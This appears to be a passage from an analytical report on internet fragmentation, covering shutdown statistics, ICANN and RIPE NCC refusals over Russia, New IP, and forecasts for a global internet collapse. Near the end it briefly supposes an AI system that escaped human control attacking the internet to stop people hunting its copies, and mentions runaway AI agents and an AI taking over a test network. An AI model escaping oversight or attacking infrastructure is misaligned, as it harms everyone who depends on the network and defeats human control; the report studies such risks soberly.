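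Researchers also divide events differently. The Internet Society recorded 59 exam shutdowns in 2025, while Access Now recorded 11 because it treats a whole exam period as one. Its six entries for Iraq cover 52 separate disruptions. Cloudflare logged ten outages in Sudan during exams in the second quarter of 2026, whereas Iran's 88-day shutdown would count as one. *Natural disasters and government interference* (Ohlsen, 2026) calls Sudan's shutdowns the most frequent government-ordered ones of that quarter.

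Multiplying users by days gives a better sense of scale. Iran has about 75 million internet users, so 106 days offline comes to roughly 8 billion user-days, or about 0.4% of the world's total between 1 January and 5 December 2026. The worst national shutdowns of the year therefore had a tiny effect on worldwide access.

### Shutdowns without an end date

Most shutdowns are short. The Internet Society found that 71% of those between 2019 and 2025 lasted a day or less and that 95% ended within 30 days. Blocks on particular services can last much longer, and those still in force had a median age of more than 900 days.

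Long shutdowns can accumulate even if the number of new shutdowns each year stays flat. If governments start 300 shutdowns a year and 5% last more than a month, that adds 15 long ones a year, and the number in force keeps growing if few of them end. Rosson and Anthonio report that 75 shutdowns in 33 countries continued from 2025 into 2026. In *Deliberately forgotten* (October 2026), they wrote that indefinite shutdowns were increasing every year.

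This makes the word "shutdown" less useful. Feldstein, who studies the subject at Carnegie, notes that it normally implies a start and an end, but that many short disruptions are turning into longer-term controls. It is no longer clear whether these are shutdowns or permanent limits on access. In Annobón, for example, people have had no access for more than two years. This differs from standing separation because residents have no working domestic network to use instead.

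Governments may also copy their neighbours. Among countries with no previous shutdown in the Internet Society's data, 9.5% had their first in years after a neighbouring country had one, compared with about 1% in other years. The Internet Society does not claim that one caused the other, because neighbours often share wars and political crises. Cambodia, for example, had its first recorded shutdown in June 2025, when it cut off internet service from Thailand during a border dispute.

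### Which restrictions lasted

No country with widespread internet access has yet separated its whole population from the global internet on a lasting basis. Iran came closest but reversed course, and Russia has done it for some mobile users at most. Temporary blocks have become permanent much more often, as they did in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine and in Myanmar after the coup.

Governments that reversed course did so for different reasons:

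- **Cost:** The Taliban gave up their national blackout within about two days, and Iran's government restored access after losing billions of dollars.
- **Protest:** Nepal banned 26 social media platforms on 4 September 2025 and lifted the ban on 8 September after mass protests. More than 75 people died in the unrest, and the prime minister resigned.
- **A change of government:** Bangladesh cut off the whole country in July 2024. After protesters forced out the prime minister, the new authorities moved to outlaw shutdowns, and Freedom House gave the country the largest improvement of any in its 2025 report.

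India has ordered more internet shutdowns than any other country since 2019. It imposed 65 in 2025, its fewest since 2017. Its longest shutdown, in Jammu and Kashmir, lasted more than 550 days.

Most of these reversals ended either a complete internet cut or a block on services that people had been using days earlier. Permanent filtering is less likely to provoke a revolt, since fewer people depend on the blocked service each year. For this reason, Russia's approach is probably harder to reverse than Iran's. Russia removes foreign services one at a time and offers a replacement, while Iran removed nearly everything at once, which made the loss obvious to everyone.

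### How many people live under each degree

Precise totals are impossible because nearly every country filters some online content and shutdowns change daily. Rough totals are still useful, and can be compared with the world's 6.3 billion internet users.

| Degree | Where | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy filtering | China, Russia, Iran and Myanmar | 1.3 billion users |
| Shutdown | Different places each day | About 75 million users during Iran's 2026 cuts, far fewer on most days |
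| Standing separation | North Korea | 26 million residents, few of them in global counts of users |
| Full split | Nowhere | None |

The first row is a minimum, because Pakistan, Vietnam, Turkey and others also block a lot. At the other extreme, the VPN company Surfshark says restrictions affected 4.6 billion people in 2025 (TechRadar, *Internet censorship hit 'half the world’s population' in 2025, Surfshark warns*, 2026). A total that large must include many people who briefly lost one app or were nowhere near a local shutdown.

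The share of the world's internet users living in standing separation depends mostly on how China is classified. If its 1.1 billion users count as filtered, the share is less than 1%. If they count as separated because they rarely leave domestic services, it rises to about 18% without any change in what the government does. Without China, counting all users in Russia and Iran along with North Korea's would bring the share only to about 3%. Anyone forecasting how many people will live in separate national networks therefore has to specify first how they classify China.

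## Weighing what holds the network together against what divides it

China, Russia and Iran filter internet traffic heavily, but they still get their domain names, address blocks and technical standards from the same organisations as everyone else. A full split would become more likely if governments could use those organisations against their enemies, or if a large country would gain more than it lost by leaving.

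### Who coordinates the shared parts

ICANN approves changes to the DNS root, so in principle it could remove a country's domain from the list that resolvers start from. In practice, when it handles requests about country domains, it mostly checks that they come from the authorised people in that country. ICANN is a Californian non-profit, so American courts and sanctions law apply to it. People who had won terrorism judgments against Iran, Syria and North Korea tried to seize those countries' domains as payment. An appeals court in Washington refused in 2016, largely because seizing them would harm ICANN and others uninvolved in the case. Congress could still pass a law ordering ICANN to delete a domain.

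Five regional registries give out address blocks and record who holds them. The RIPE NCC, whose region includes Europe, Russia and the Middle East, operates under Dutch law and has frozen the registrations of members under EU sanctions. Those members can't acquire or transfer addresses, but they can still use the ones they have. In 2021 a court in Mauritius froze the bank accounts of Africa's registry, AFRINIC, during a dispute with a member, and AFRINIC later went about three years without a working board. African networks kept exchanging traffic, because routers don't check with a registry before passing on a route.

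The IETF has even less that a government could seize. It publishes standards that companies can choose to use. *E PLURIBUS ENUM* quotes the IETF as saying it refused to design wiretapping into them because national laws differ too much. Governments could still make operators add wiretapping without the IETF's help. Russia did much the same with its inspection boxes, which work on top of the shared standards.

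### What Ukraine asked for

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke .ru, its Cyrillic equivalent .рф and the old Soviet domain .su. CircleID's *Ukrainian Representatives to ICANN Ask for Russia’s Domain to Be Revoked* reports that Ukraine also asked ICANN to help revoke the TLS certificates of sites using those domains and to shut down root server copies in Moscow and St Petersburg. Ukraine separately asked the RIPE NCC to withdraw its Russian members' right to use their addresses. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital minister, argued that Russian propaganda sites had made atrocities possible. According to Silicon UK, the plan would have blocked five million domains.

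ICANN refused Ukraine's request within days. Its chief executive, Göran Marby, replied that ICANN had no power to impose sanctions and that agreed policies did not let it disconnect a country's domain on its own initiative. Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask* quotes his warning of "devastating and permanent effects" on trust in the system if one country could have another's domain removed. Andrew Sullivan, who then ran the Internet Society, said that unplugging another country was as wrong as unplugging one's own.

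The RIPE NCC (2022) refused on 10 March, saying it had no mandate for such a step and had to follow Dutch law and the policies its community had agreed. It also objected that deleting registrations would probably have no immediate effect on Russian traffic, but would make it harder for operators elsewhere to see where traffic came from and decide whether to block it.

Mallory Knodel of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American think tank, had told CNN that losing the addresses could make Russian sites disappear and leave Russian phones unable to reach the wider internet. The RIPE NCC was probably closer to the truth, because a network with no registration can keep announcing its addresses as long as its neighbours accept them. Its RPKI records would disappear, but networks accept routes that have no record. To do serious damage, the registry would have had to publish records that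 contradicted the Russian routes.

Deleting .ru would have been more effective, at least abroad. Most resolvers outside Russia would have lost the domain within about two days, while Russian providers could have kept it working from their national copy of the root's data. A .ru address would then have worked in Moscow but not in Berlin, and ICANN would have created part of a full split. Closing the root server copies in Russia would have achieved the least, because Russian resolvers would have used copies elsewhere.

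Both organisations refused a foreign government that had no legal power over them. An order from the US or Dutch government would be much harder to refuse, and neither organisation has received one like this. According to Domain Incite, nothing in Marby's letter stops ICANN from retiring .su under its normal rules.

### What companies cut off

Private companies went further than ICANN and the RIPE NCC. Within two weeks of the invasion, Cogent and Lumen, two of the world's largest carriers, announced that they would stop serving Russian customers. Russian networks moved traffic to other carriers and stayed connected.

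American sanctions on Russia and Iran make exceptions for internet communications, partly so that people there can still reach outside news. But companies may block more than the law requires, because breaking sanctions is expensive. CircleID's *When a Link Becomes a Border* describes tests that Imad Payande ran from an Iranian address. LinkedIn opened normally, but a link from its link-shortening service failed, even though the name lookup and certificate check had succeeded. The same link worked through a VPN. The network had delivered the request, but a server at the other end rejected it, probably because it came from Iran.

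America's allies worry about sanctions too. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had never cut off service to the court itself. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative.

### Europe's plans for independence

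Cases like this help explain why European governments want "digital sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign technology companies. According to Ifri, one of the main causes of fragmentation is that the United States uses privately owned American internet infrastructure as an instrument of power. Hiebert (2026), in *The Splinternet Has Arrived*, also points to the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that keeps American companies' servers under US authority even when the servers are abroad.

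Some of Europe's largest companies support EuroStack, a plan to build up European cloud computing, AI, networks and online platforms. Francesca Bria and her co-authors set out the plan in 2025 and estimated its cost at about €300 billion over ten years. If it succeeded, a French hospital might keep its records with a European company instead of Amazon, but a doctor in Canada could still open the hospital's website. Project Liberty's *The rise of the Splinternet* (2025) warns that the global internet is disappearing, yet accepts that digital sovereignty "doesn't require isolation".

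A country can also require companies to store data locally without splitting the network. Since 2015 Russia has required companies to store Russians' personal data inside the country. A foreign company can comply by renting a server in Moscow, and its users abroad will notice nothing. Users lose access when a government blocks a service for not complying, as Russia did with LinkedIn in 2016.

| Measure | What changes | Do networks still exchange traffic? |
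|---|---|---|
| Data-location law | Where companies keep records | Yes |
| A company refuses users from a sanctioned country | Access to one service | Yes |
| National filter | Access to chosen sites | Yes, except for what the filter drops |
| A carrier drops a country's operators | Paths and prices | Yes, through other carriers |
| Rival DNS root | Where a name leads | Yes, but the same name may lead to different sites |
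| Incompatible network protocol | How data travels | Only through equipment that translates |

Only the last two rows describe a full split. Most of what people call digital sovereignty belongs in the first.

### China's attempt to replace the protocols

In September 2019, Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry proposed that the ITU develop a new kind of network using a protocol system called New IP (Internet Society, 2020). ETNO, which represents European telecom operators, quotes them as calling for "a top-down design for the future network". Huawei argued that existing protocols would struggle to support uses such as holographic calls and to connect very different kinds of network. Hogewoning, who followed the talks for the RIPE NCC, concluded that the long-term aim was to replace the internet's basic protocols.

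Critics thought the technical case was weak. According to Indian Defence Review, they replied that the existing protocols were built to join different kinds of network, and that standards groups were already working on most of the other problems. The IETF objected to designing a whole system from the top down. The Internet Society feared the result would be several networks that could not work together.

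In December 2020 two ITU study groups declined to take up New IP. RIPE NCC's *Status update ITU discussions* (2021) reports that it had little support beyond the small group that proposed it. But parts of it reappeared in later proposals. The Internet Society lists two related ones from March 2021, one of them on "polymorphic networking", and DNS Research Federation's *Standards* found others at both the ITU and the IETF as late as July 2022.

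The federation is right that New IP did not simply go away. But the ITU's technical standards are voluntary, so even if it had approved New IP, equipment makers and operators abroad would have had to choose it over protocols that already connect 6.3 billion people. China has meanwhile invested heavily in IPv6, the newer version of the ordinary Internet Protocol.

### A split that starts with encryption

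Encryption standards could divide the network more easily. In group discussions described in *Irrelevant carrots and non-existent sticks* (2025), experts worried that countries would adopt new quantum-resistant standards that exclude one another. In one example, one country required hybrid encryption, which combines an old algorithm with a new one so that an attacker has to break both, and another country prohibited it. No connection between the two could obey both laws. The experts thought standards were unlikely to match by chance and would be extremely hard to reconcile later. China began looking for its own quantum-resistant algorithms in 2025.

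Websites can usually avoid this problem by supporting several algorithms, because a browser and a server start each connection by choosing one that both accept. The danger comes from laws that both require domestic algorithms and forbid foreign ones. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 make such a conflict a little more likely, because governments that rush to replace their encryption have less time to coordinate.

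Mobile networks may diverge less sharply. *Will there be a 7G?* (2026) considers three possible outcomes, including partly incompatible blocs, but rates regional variants of one common standard as the most likely. Separate standards would make phones and network equipment more expensive, because manufacturers could no longer sell the same products everywhere.

### Separate AI systems

China offers developing countries networks, training and finance as a package, and Hiebert reports that they can now easily add free Chinese AI models. Washington promotes American technology just as determinedly. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, and the Chinese government allows only approved chatbots. People in different blocs may therefore get quite different answers to the same question. But a Kenyan company that uses a Chinese model can still sell to German customers over the same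 internet.

AI could also make isolation easier by reducing how often people visit foreign sites. Hiebert cites findings that only about 1% of users click on the links in Google's AI summaries, and that people follow links from chatbots even less often. Someone who rarely opens a foreign site will hardly notice losing it, so a government with a good domestic chatbot might meet less resistance to an allowlist. The chatbot's operator would still need foreign sites to keep its answers current, but the government could give that one company access.

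An opinion article on CircleID predicts that AI companies will run private networks with their own ways of finding services, leaving ICANN and the IETF with little to do. There isn't much evidence for this yet. Google and Amazon have had huge private networks for years, but they use ordinary internet protocols, and AI agents still find most online services by domain name.

### What a country would give up

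Network effects, which Mueller expects to hold the internet together, are much stronger for small countries than for large ones. When a country leaves, its people lose contact with all users outside it, while everyone else loses contact only with the users inside it. Iran has about 1% of the world's users, so Iranians would lose 99% of their possible contacts and everyone else would lose 1%. China has about 17%, so its users would lose 83%. If the internet split into two blocs of equal size, users in each would lose half, so a country would lose far fewer contacts by leaving with allies than by leaving alone.

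This treats every contact as equally valuable, but most people talk mainly to others who share their language, so it exaggerates the loss, especially for China. Countries would find trade harder to give up. The World Trade Organization (WTO) estimated that exports of services delivered online were worth more than $4 trillion in 2023. Even China depends on foreign software.

Above all, a government that wants control doesn't need incompatible protocols. With a filter, it can block a newspaper, leave a bank's foreign connections open and change its mind the next day. If it switched to incompatible protocols, it would lose that flexibility and have to replace or update nearly every phone and router in the country. Chinese manufacturers would also have to build separate products for export, and Chinese and Russian spies would find it harder to reach foreign networks.

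Fear of attack is the most plausible reason to accept these drawbacks. A government that expected AI-driven attacks from abroad might want a network that foreign machines could not contact. But blocking incoming connections at the border would give it much of that protection without new protocols. Isolation would not remove an intruder already inside, and it would cut the country off from software patches.

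### What the cost estimates measure

Nobody has a good estimate of what a full split would cost. The available figures measure smaller disruptions.

The usual method for estimating the cost of a shutdown multiplies a country's economic output for the days lost by the share that depends on the internet. If annual output is $400 billion and the share is 5%, one day costs $400 billion / 365 × 0.05, or about $55 million. Darrell West of Brookings used a similar method to estimate that 81 shutdowns had cost at least $2.4 billion in the year to June 2016. FactNameh's figure for Iran, $40 million a day, is similar to the $55 million in the example.

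This method doesn't work for a permanent separation. In this example, it gives a yearly loss of 5% of output however badly isolation hurts factories, universities and foreign investment. It also leaves out how people adapt, such as by switching to domestic services.

In a 2025 analysis, OECD and WTO economists estimated how restrictions on moving data between countries affect the cost of trade, then put the results into a model of the world economy. In the model, world output would be nearly 5% lower if every country fully restricted data flows, and about 1% lower if rival blocs restricted flows between each other. Those results depend heavily on the assumed trade costs, and they assume the networks remain connected. A full split would probably cost more, at least until companies had rebuilt what they lost.

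### What governments agreed at the UN

In December 2025 governments completed WSIS+20, a review of the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, which set the broad terms of internet governance in 2003 and 2005. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) keeps governance "global and multi-stakeholder", meaning that companies, engineers and civil society groups take part alongside governments. It calls for cooperation against fragmentation and for states to refrain from internet shutdowns. It also makes the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly discussion meeting, permanent.

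The resolution is not binding, and Iran began its January shutdown 22 days after the Assembly adopted it. Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* reports that governments reached consensus despite significant reservations from several delegations. Governments have since interpreted the text differently. In ICANN's *Geopolitical, Legislative, and Regulatory Developments Update* (2026), staff welcomed the resolution as support for the existing system. The RCC, a group of telecom authorities mostly from former Soviet states, presents it as support for a "multilateral approach", which usually means one led by governments. APC's *The World Summit on the Information Society*, by an adviser to the review, calls the resolution largely rhetorical and says nothing stronger was feasible.

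A UN commission repeated the main commitments in April 2026, and the permanent forum is due to hold its first meeting in Nairobi in mid-December. The ITU has had a more serious dispute over its telecommunications treaty, which has existed in two versions since governments disagreed in 2012 about adding provisions on the internet. In January 2026 the RCC (2026) reported proposals from Belarus, Tajikistan and Russian telecom companies, among others, on revising the treaty and calling a new conference to negotiate it. In November a group of African countries submitted its own proposal on reviewing the treaty, as CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* reports.

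Countries took these disputes to the ITU's four-yearly conference in Doha. The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) warned beforehand that governments might use it to expand the ITU's authority over internet standards and network design. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 countries attended and 158 signed the final documents on 27 November. The ITU's closing announcement does not explain how the countries settled the internet proposals, and only authorised users can read the documents.

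A larger role for the ITU would give governments more influence over future standards, but it would not split the network by itself. Countries have been divided between two versions of the telecommunications treaty for 14 years, and phone calls between them still work.

### Is a full split coming?

People who expect a full split think many small separations will add up. Francesca Musiani, of France's national research centre, told Hiebert that companies are already adapting products to regional political demands and may end up with "parallel ecosystems with limited compatibility". Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, expects a vicious circle in which countries seeking safety through independence make cooperation harder and everyone less secure.

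A full split could develop without anyone planning it. Russia already has its own copy of the root's data and its own certificate authority. China could require its own encryption, and its allies might follow. In a war over Taiwan, each side might then stop accepting the other's certificates and domain names.

Mueller still thinks fitting the internet inside national borders "can never work", as he told Hiebert. He notes that while other international institutions have broken down, the naming system and address registries have stayed global, and he links this to their independence from governments.

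Events since 2022 mostly support him. ICANN and the RIPE NCC kept serving Russia during Europe's largest war since 1945, and Russia kept using their systems. New IP failed to win support, and Iran reconnected after 86 days. Hiebert cites Max in Russia and Iran's National Information Network as examples of some governments "replacing the internet altogether", but both are domestic services that use the same protocols as the rest of the world.

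Tight national control within one technical network therefore looks more stable than a full split. The internet could still be unfree, because a government can limit its whole population to a list of approved sites and services without changing any protocol. A clear warning sign of a full split would be a large country making its providers use altered root data, or banning the encryption that foreign browsers use. An American or European order to delete an enemy country's domain or addresses would be at least as serious, because the targeted country would then need its own system to stay online and would have little reason to give it up after the crisis.

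## Turning the evidence into probabilities

A full split and a global collapse both look unlikely, but "unlikely" could mean a chance of one in ten or one in a thousand, and a government would prepare very differently depending on which it is. Published forecasts are a starting point, although most of them concern smaller events.

### Forecasts whose deadlines have passed

Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I* (2005) surveyed technology specialists in autumn 2004, and most agreed that a "devastating attack" would hit information networks or the American power grid within ten years. Pew Research Center (2014) asked whether, by 2025, a major cyberattack would cause "widespread harm" to a nation's security and defences, meaning significant loss of life or tens of billions of dollars in losses. Most respondents said yes, as eWEEK reported.

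Forecasting sites instead ask people for a probability, and publish rules for deciding the answer. On Metaculus, one of the largest, *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) was about disasters widely attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025. Three other Metaculus questions date from 2022: *Will CAIDA measure a major disruption of the Ukrainian internet*, *Will Russia or Russia-based actors cut an undersea internet cable before 2023?* and *Will North Korea have internet failures on 4 or more days*. The most recent question, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), covered critical infrastructure in the G20 countries.

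| Event | People asked | Forecast | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devastating attack on networks or the US grid by 2014 | 1,286 | 66% agreed | No clear case |
| Cyberattack does a nation widespread harm by 2025 | 1,642 | 61% said yes | No clear case |
| Major 24-hour disruption in Ukraine before August 2022 | 206 | 1% | No |
| Russia cuts an undersea internet cable before 2023 | 57 | 1% | No |
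| North Korean internet fails on four or more days, March to July 2022 | 50 | 30% | No |
| AI cyberattack causes a $1 billion infrastructure disaster before 2025 | 84 | 0.5% | No |
| State attack using AI disrupts G20 infrastructure before July 2026 | 67 | 4% | No |

NotPetya came closest to the harm Pew described in 2014. It cost about $10 billion worldwide, but only $560 million of that was in Ukraine, according to The Loop's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*. The experts therefore seem to have been too pessimistic. However, the fact that 66% of them agreed does not imply a 66% probability, since anyone who thought an attack only slightly more likely than not would also have agreed.

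The forecasting sites look better, but five "no" answers are only weak evidence of their accuracy. If all five probabilities were right and the events were independent, there would be about a 65% chance that none of them happened. The percentages are also final forecasts, made when little time was left for the events to happen. RAND's question is the most informative, because even a two-hour outage could have counted. But a "yes" also required public evidence that the attacker used AI and had ties to a state, which investigators often can't establish quickly.

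### Forecasts that are still open

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, each of whom rated only risks in their own field. On average, those who rated AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks gave a 21% chance of catastrophe by late 2030, or 12% if governments and companies made cost-effective efforts to prevent it. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The category included biological weapons, so many of these catastrophes would leave the internet working.

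Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* used a lower threshold in May and June 2026: an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) gave it 70%. Both groups saw a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031. For experts, that implies roughly a 16% chance by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25). They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from AI errors in critical infrastructure. The 16% is weak evidence about a worldwide outage, because a single AI-caused train crash that killed 50 people would also count.

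CyberCube and Munich Re's *Key insights into systemic cyber risk* is closer to the subject. Most of the 93 security experts surveyed thought a severe malware attack could infect a quarter of the world's systems, but did not foresee one that fully compromised more than half. They thought a broad cloud outage of more than 72 hours was unlikely but possible; a global collapse would have to last more than twice that long.

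One forecast of a deliberate worldwide disconnection, FutureSearch's *Before January 1, 2028, will a coordinated, large-scale shutdown or disconnection*, gives a 1% chance that several countries will shut down much of the internet in response to an AI catastrophe. It seems to be the work of an AI system rather than a group of forecasters. It is based partly on the claim that AI attackers are still far too weak to cause such a catastrophe, which is harder to defend after the December test of GPT-6.2 Astra. Its other argument, that a shutdown would be ruinous and that response plans call for isolating only the affected networks, still holds.

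### What investors charge for the risk

Insurers sell some of their cyber risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, which lose value if a specified disaster happens. Artemis, a trade news site, gives figures for one covering the insurer Beazley. Modelling put the chance that Beazley's losses would reach $1 billion at 0.98%, and the chance that they would reach $500 million, where a riskier part of the bond starts to pay out, at 2.33%. The sellers offered investors in that part at least 10.75%, though their expected loss was 2.05%. The gap suggests that investors want to be paid for the possibility that the model is wrong.

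Another bond, from the reinsurer Hannover Re, covers long outages at major cloud providers. Investors paid 93% of its face value, according to Artemis, and should get the full value back in April 2027 if no such outage happens. Ignoring interest, they would break even at a 7% chance of losing everything, so they presumably think the chance is lower.

These are useful checks on estimates for large cloud failures and cyberattacks. We can't use them to price a global collapse, because its losses would be far larger than $1 billion at one insurer.

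### What 43 quiet years can tell us

RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* explains that forecasters often start with how frequently something has happened and then adjust for what has changed. The modern internet dates from January 1983, when the American research network ARPANET adopted the protocols that networks still use. The internet has not collapsed globally in the roughly 43 years since.

Laplace's rule turns such a record into a probability. It begins by treating every yearly probability from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, then gives more weight to those that fit the record. If the yearly probability is p, the chance of 43 years without a collapse is (1 − p)^43, so small values of p get the most weight. The weighted average comes to

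(0 + 1)/(43 + 2) = 2.2% a year

where the 0 is the number of collapses so far. This is crude, mainly because the starting assumption is so odd. In 1983, with no record at all, the rule would have given a 50% chance of collapse in the first year. Another common starting assumption, which gives more weight to probabilities near 0 and 100%, produces 0.5/44, or 1.1%. Laplace's rule also ignores causes. It gives 2.2% for a collapse that starts in routing and another 2.2% each for naming, encryption and cables, which together come to nearly 9%.

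Going 43 years without a collapse is strong evidence against a high yearly risk. If the risk had been 10% every year, the chance of this would have been only 1%. But the chance is 38% at a yearly risk of 2.2%, and 98% at 0.05%. Those two chances differ by less than a factor of three, so the record alone isn't enough to tell whether the yearly risk is 2.2% or a small fraction of that.

AI makes the record even less useful. No model had taken over AISI's weakly defended test network before April 2026, so there are only about eight months of experience with attackers this capable. Defenders now have similar tools, and nobody knows which side will gain more.

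Smaller disasters provide more data. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) counts 24 major cyber events since 1998, nearly one a year. The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* finds that they have become more frequent but less severe, and puts total losses through 2024 at $326.4 billion and the average loss at $13.1 billion. Only two, the SoBig worm in 2003 and MyDoom in 2004, cost more than 0.3% of American economic output. The trend suggests that more frequent attacks don't necessarily make a collapse more likely.

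Near misses also help estimate the risk of serious global degradation. Facebook's 2021 outage affected enough people to qualify but ended within hours. If an outage that large happens once every five years, and one in ten lasts a full day, the risk is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% a year. Both inputs are guesses. According to Digital Watch's *Critical information infrastructure protection* (2009), the World Economic Forum once gave a 10–20% chance of a major breakdown in critical information infrastructure within a decade, which works out to about 1–2% a year.

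### Breaking a collapse into steps

A forecaster can also list the steps that would have to happen for AI to cause a global collapse within a given year, and estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened. The table shows two sets of numbers invented to illustrate the method.

| Step | Low set | High set | Low set's total if only this step is raised |
|---|---|---|---|
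| A capable AI system is in the wrong hands or out of control | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.09% |
| It leads to an attempt or accident that could spread worldwide | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.15% |
| The damage reaches enough independent networks | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.20% |
| The outage lasts through a week of repairs | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.10% |
| All four | 0.05% | 2.2% | – |

Multiplying the low set gives 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.05%, and multiplying the high set gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 = about 2.2%. The high result matches Laplace's figure by coincidence, since Laplace's figure covers every cause of collapse, not just AI. If the annual risk stays the same, the two sets give about 0.5% and 20% over ten years.

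Halving the probability of any one step halves the total, so the most uncertain step affects the estimate most. That step is the spread to independent networks, where the high number is four times the low one. By comparison, raising the first step from 0.5 to 0.9 less than doubles the total. Better evidence on how many large operators share the same vulnerable software would therefore improve the estimate more than another test of how well AI can hack.

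The evidence favors the high number for some steps and the low number for others. The high number for the first step looks realistic for 2027, because open models may match today's best hacking systems by about the middle of that year. The low number for spread is easier to defend, because networks use varied equipment and have separate owners. For repairs, the high number is more plausible than it first seems, because operators hit by a worldwide attack would compete for the same engineers and spare parts. Multiplying these by the low number for an attempt gives 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.18% a year.

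### When steps share a cause

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used the same approach for nine kinds of cyberattack, from simple phishing to sabotage of infrastructure. They assume that an attacker has to succeed at every step, which they call a first approximation because it leaves out partial success and steps that help an attack but are not essential. They also asked experts for only one probability per type of step, although an attacker who has found a way to move through a network may be able to reuse it. The nine security experts they consulted disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success at each step. They advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, says it is still unclear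 whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much a given AI ability helps with one step of an attack.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives a badly wrong result if a forecaster estimates each step separately and overlooks a shared cause. Suppose there is a 5% chance of war between major powers in a given year. In wartime, the chance of an attempt is 80%, of wide spread 40%, and of an outage of more than a week 70%. In peacetime, the chances are about 6%, 3% and 17%. Weighted by the chances of war and peace, these average about 10%, 5% and 20%, the same as the low set.

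With the first step still at 0.5, the wartime total is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 11.2%. The peacetime total is less than 0.02%. Weighting these totals by the chances of war and peace gives nearly 0.6%, almost all of it from war. That is more than ten times the 0.05% from multiplying the average probabilities of the steps. A flaw in software used by both the attackers' targets and repair crews would similarly raise the total above the product of the averages.

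These numbers are also invented, but the direction of the error is probably right, because most of the causes that make an attack more likely to spread also slow repairs. A risk between 0.1% and 1% a year is therefore easier to defend than either 0.05% or 2.2%.

### Who would want the internet to stop?

The chance of an attempt depends partly on motive, and most attackers need the internet. Criminals use it to find victims and collect payment. Spies want the networks they have hacked to keep running. An AI system that had escaped human control would probably need data centres, electricity and a way for its copies to communicate. It might still attack the network if it had enough computing power of its own and expected people to use the internet to hunt for its copies, but this is speculation.

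War is the clearest exception, because a state will destroy communications when it invades, as Russia did when it attacked Viasat's modems. But a state at war usually wants to cut off its enemy while staying connected itself, which is difficult with a self-spreading weapon. NotPetya was aimed at Ukraine but also damaged Russian companies. States have caused a fairly small share of the worst losses so far. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes* estimates that they caused $40 billion in losses over 26 years, about an eighth of The Loop's figure for all cyber catastrophes. It also suggests that the Yaha attack of 2003 may be the only large-scale case of cyber war. That record includes no direct war between major powers, which is when a state would have the strongest reason to try to disable the internet.

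An extortionist could threaten to collapse the global internet without wanting to do it. The extortionist would have to shut down a few networks first to be believed, and those outages could spread further than intended. But victims need working networks to pay, and they will pay only if they think the attacker can stop the damage. Extortion is therefore more likely to cause regional outages than a global one.

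Accidents require no motive, as the Morris worm showed. A runaway AI agent or a badly tested emergency patch could cause one today. Accidents raise the chance of the second step, but they are usually easier to reverse than attacks, so an outage is less likely to last more than a week.

### The chance of each degree of division

Filtering already happens, and at least one shutdown somewhere next year is practically certain. Access Now recorded shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, roughly 27% of the world's countries, but the risk varies enormously between countries and few are close to that average. Schneier on Security's *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* (2025) lists 855 incidents in India and 149 in Myanmar. A country that has never had a shutdown has about a 1% chance of having its first in an ordinary year.

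Forecasts of longer national cuts depend heavily on wording. In 2024, the question *Will any country physically disconnect from the internet for over a week* stood at 65% on Manifold, a play-money prediction site, with only seven traders and a deadline of the end of 2029. Iran has since twice cut off most of its people for more than a week, but the question requires a government to sever every connection "without exception", and some Iranian networks stayed online both times.

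Traders also misjudged how soon Iran would reconnect. In mid-May 2026, Polymarket's *Internet Access restored in Iran by...?* gave a 6% chance of restoration by 31 May and 77% by the end of the year. The government began restoring access on 26 May. Orrery's *Internet Access restored in Iran by...?* quotes the detailed rules that determined whether this counted. One rule compared traffic only with its peak over the previous four weeks, so after a long blackout even a weak recovery could satisfy it. Events with a 6% chance do sometimes happen, but the case shows that a government can suddenly reverse a policy that looks settled.

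Predictions about Russia have been wrong in the other direction. In March 2022 a leaked government letter told state websites to strengthen their security and move to Russian hosting, and some observers took it as preparation for leaving the global internet. Russia denied this (Meyer, 2022, *Russia’s denying that it’s about to cut itself off*), and it is still connected. In the same month the Carnegie Endowment forecast that full blackouts would become less common as governments moved to more selective controls. That forecast fits Russia well, but Iran and Afghanistan have since imposed national blackouts.

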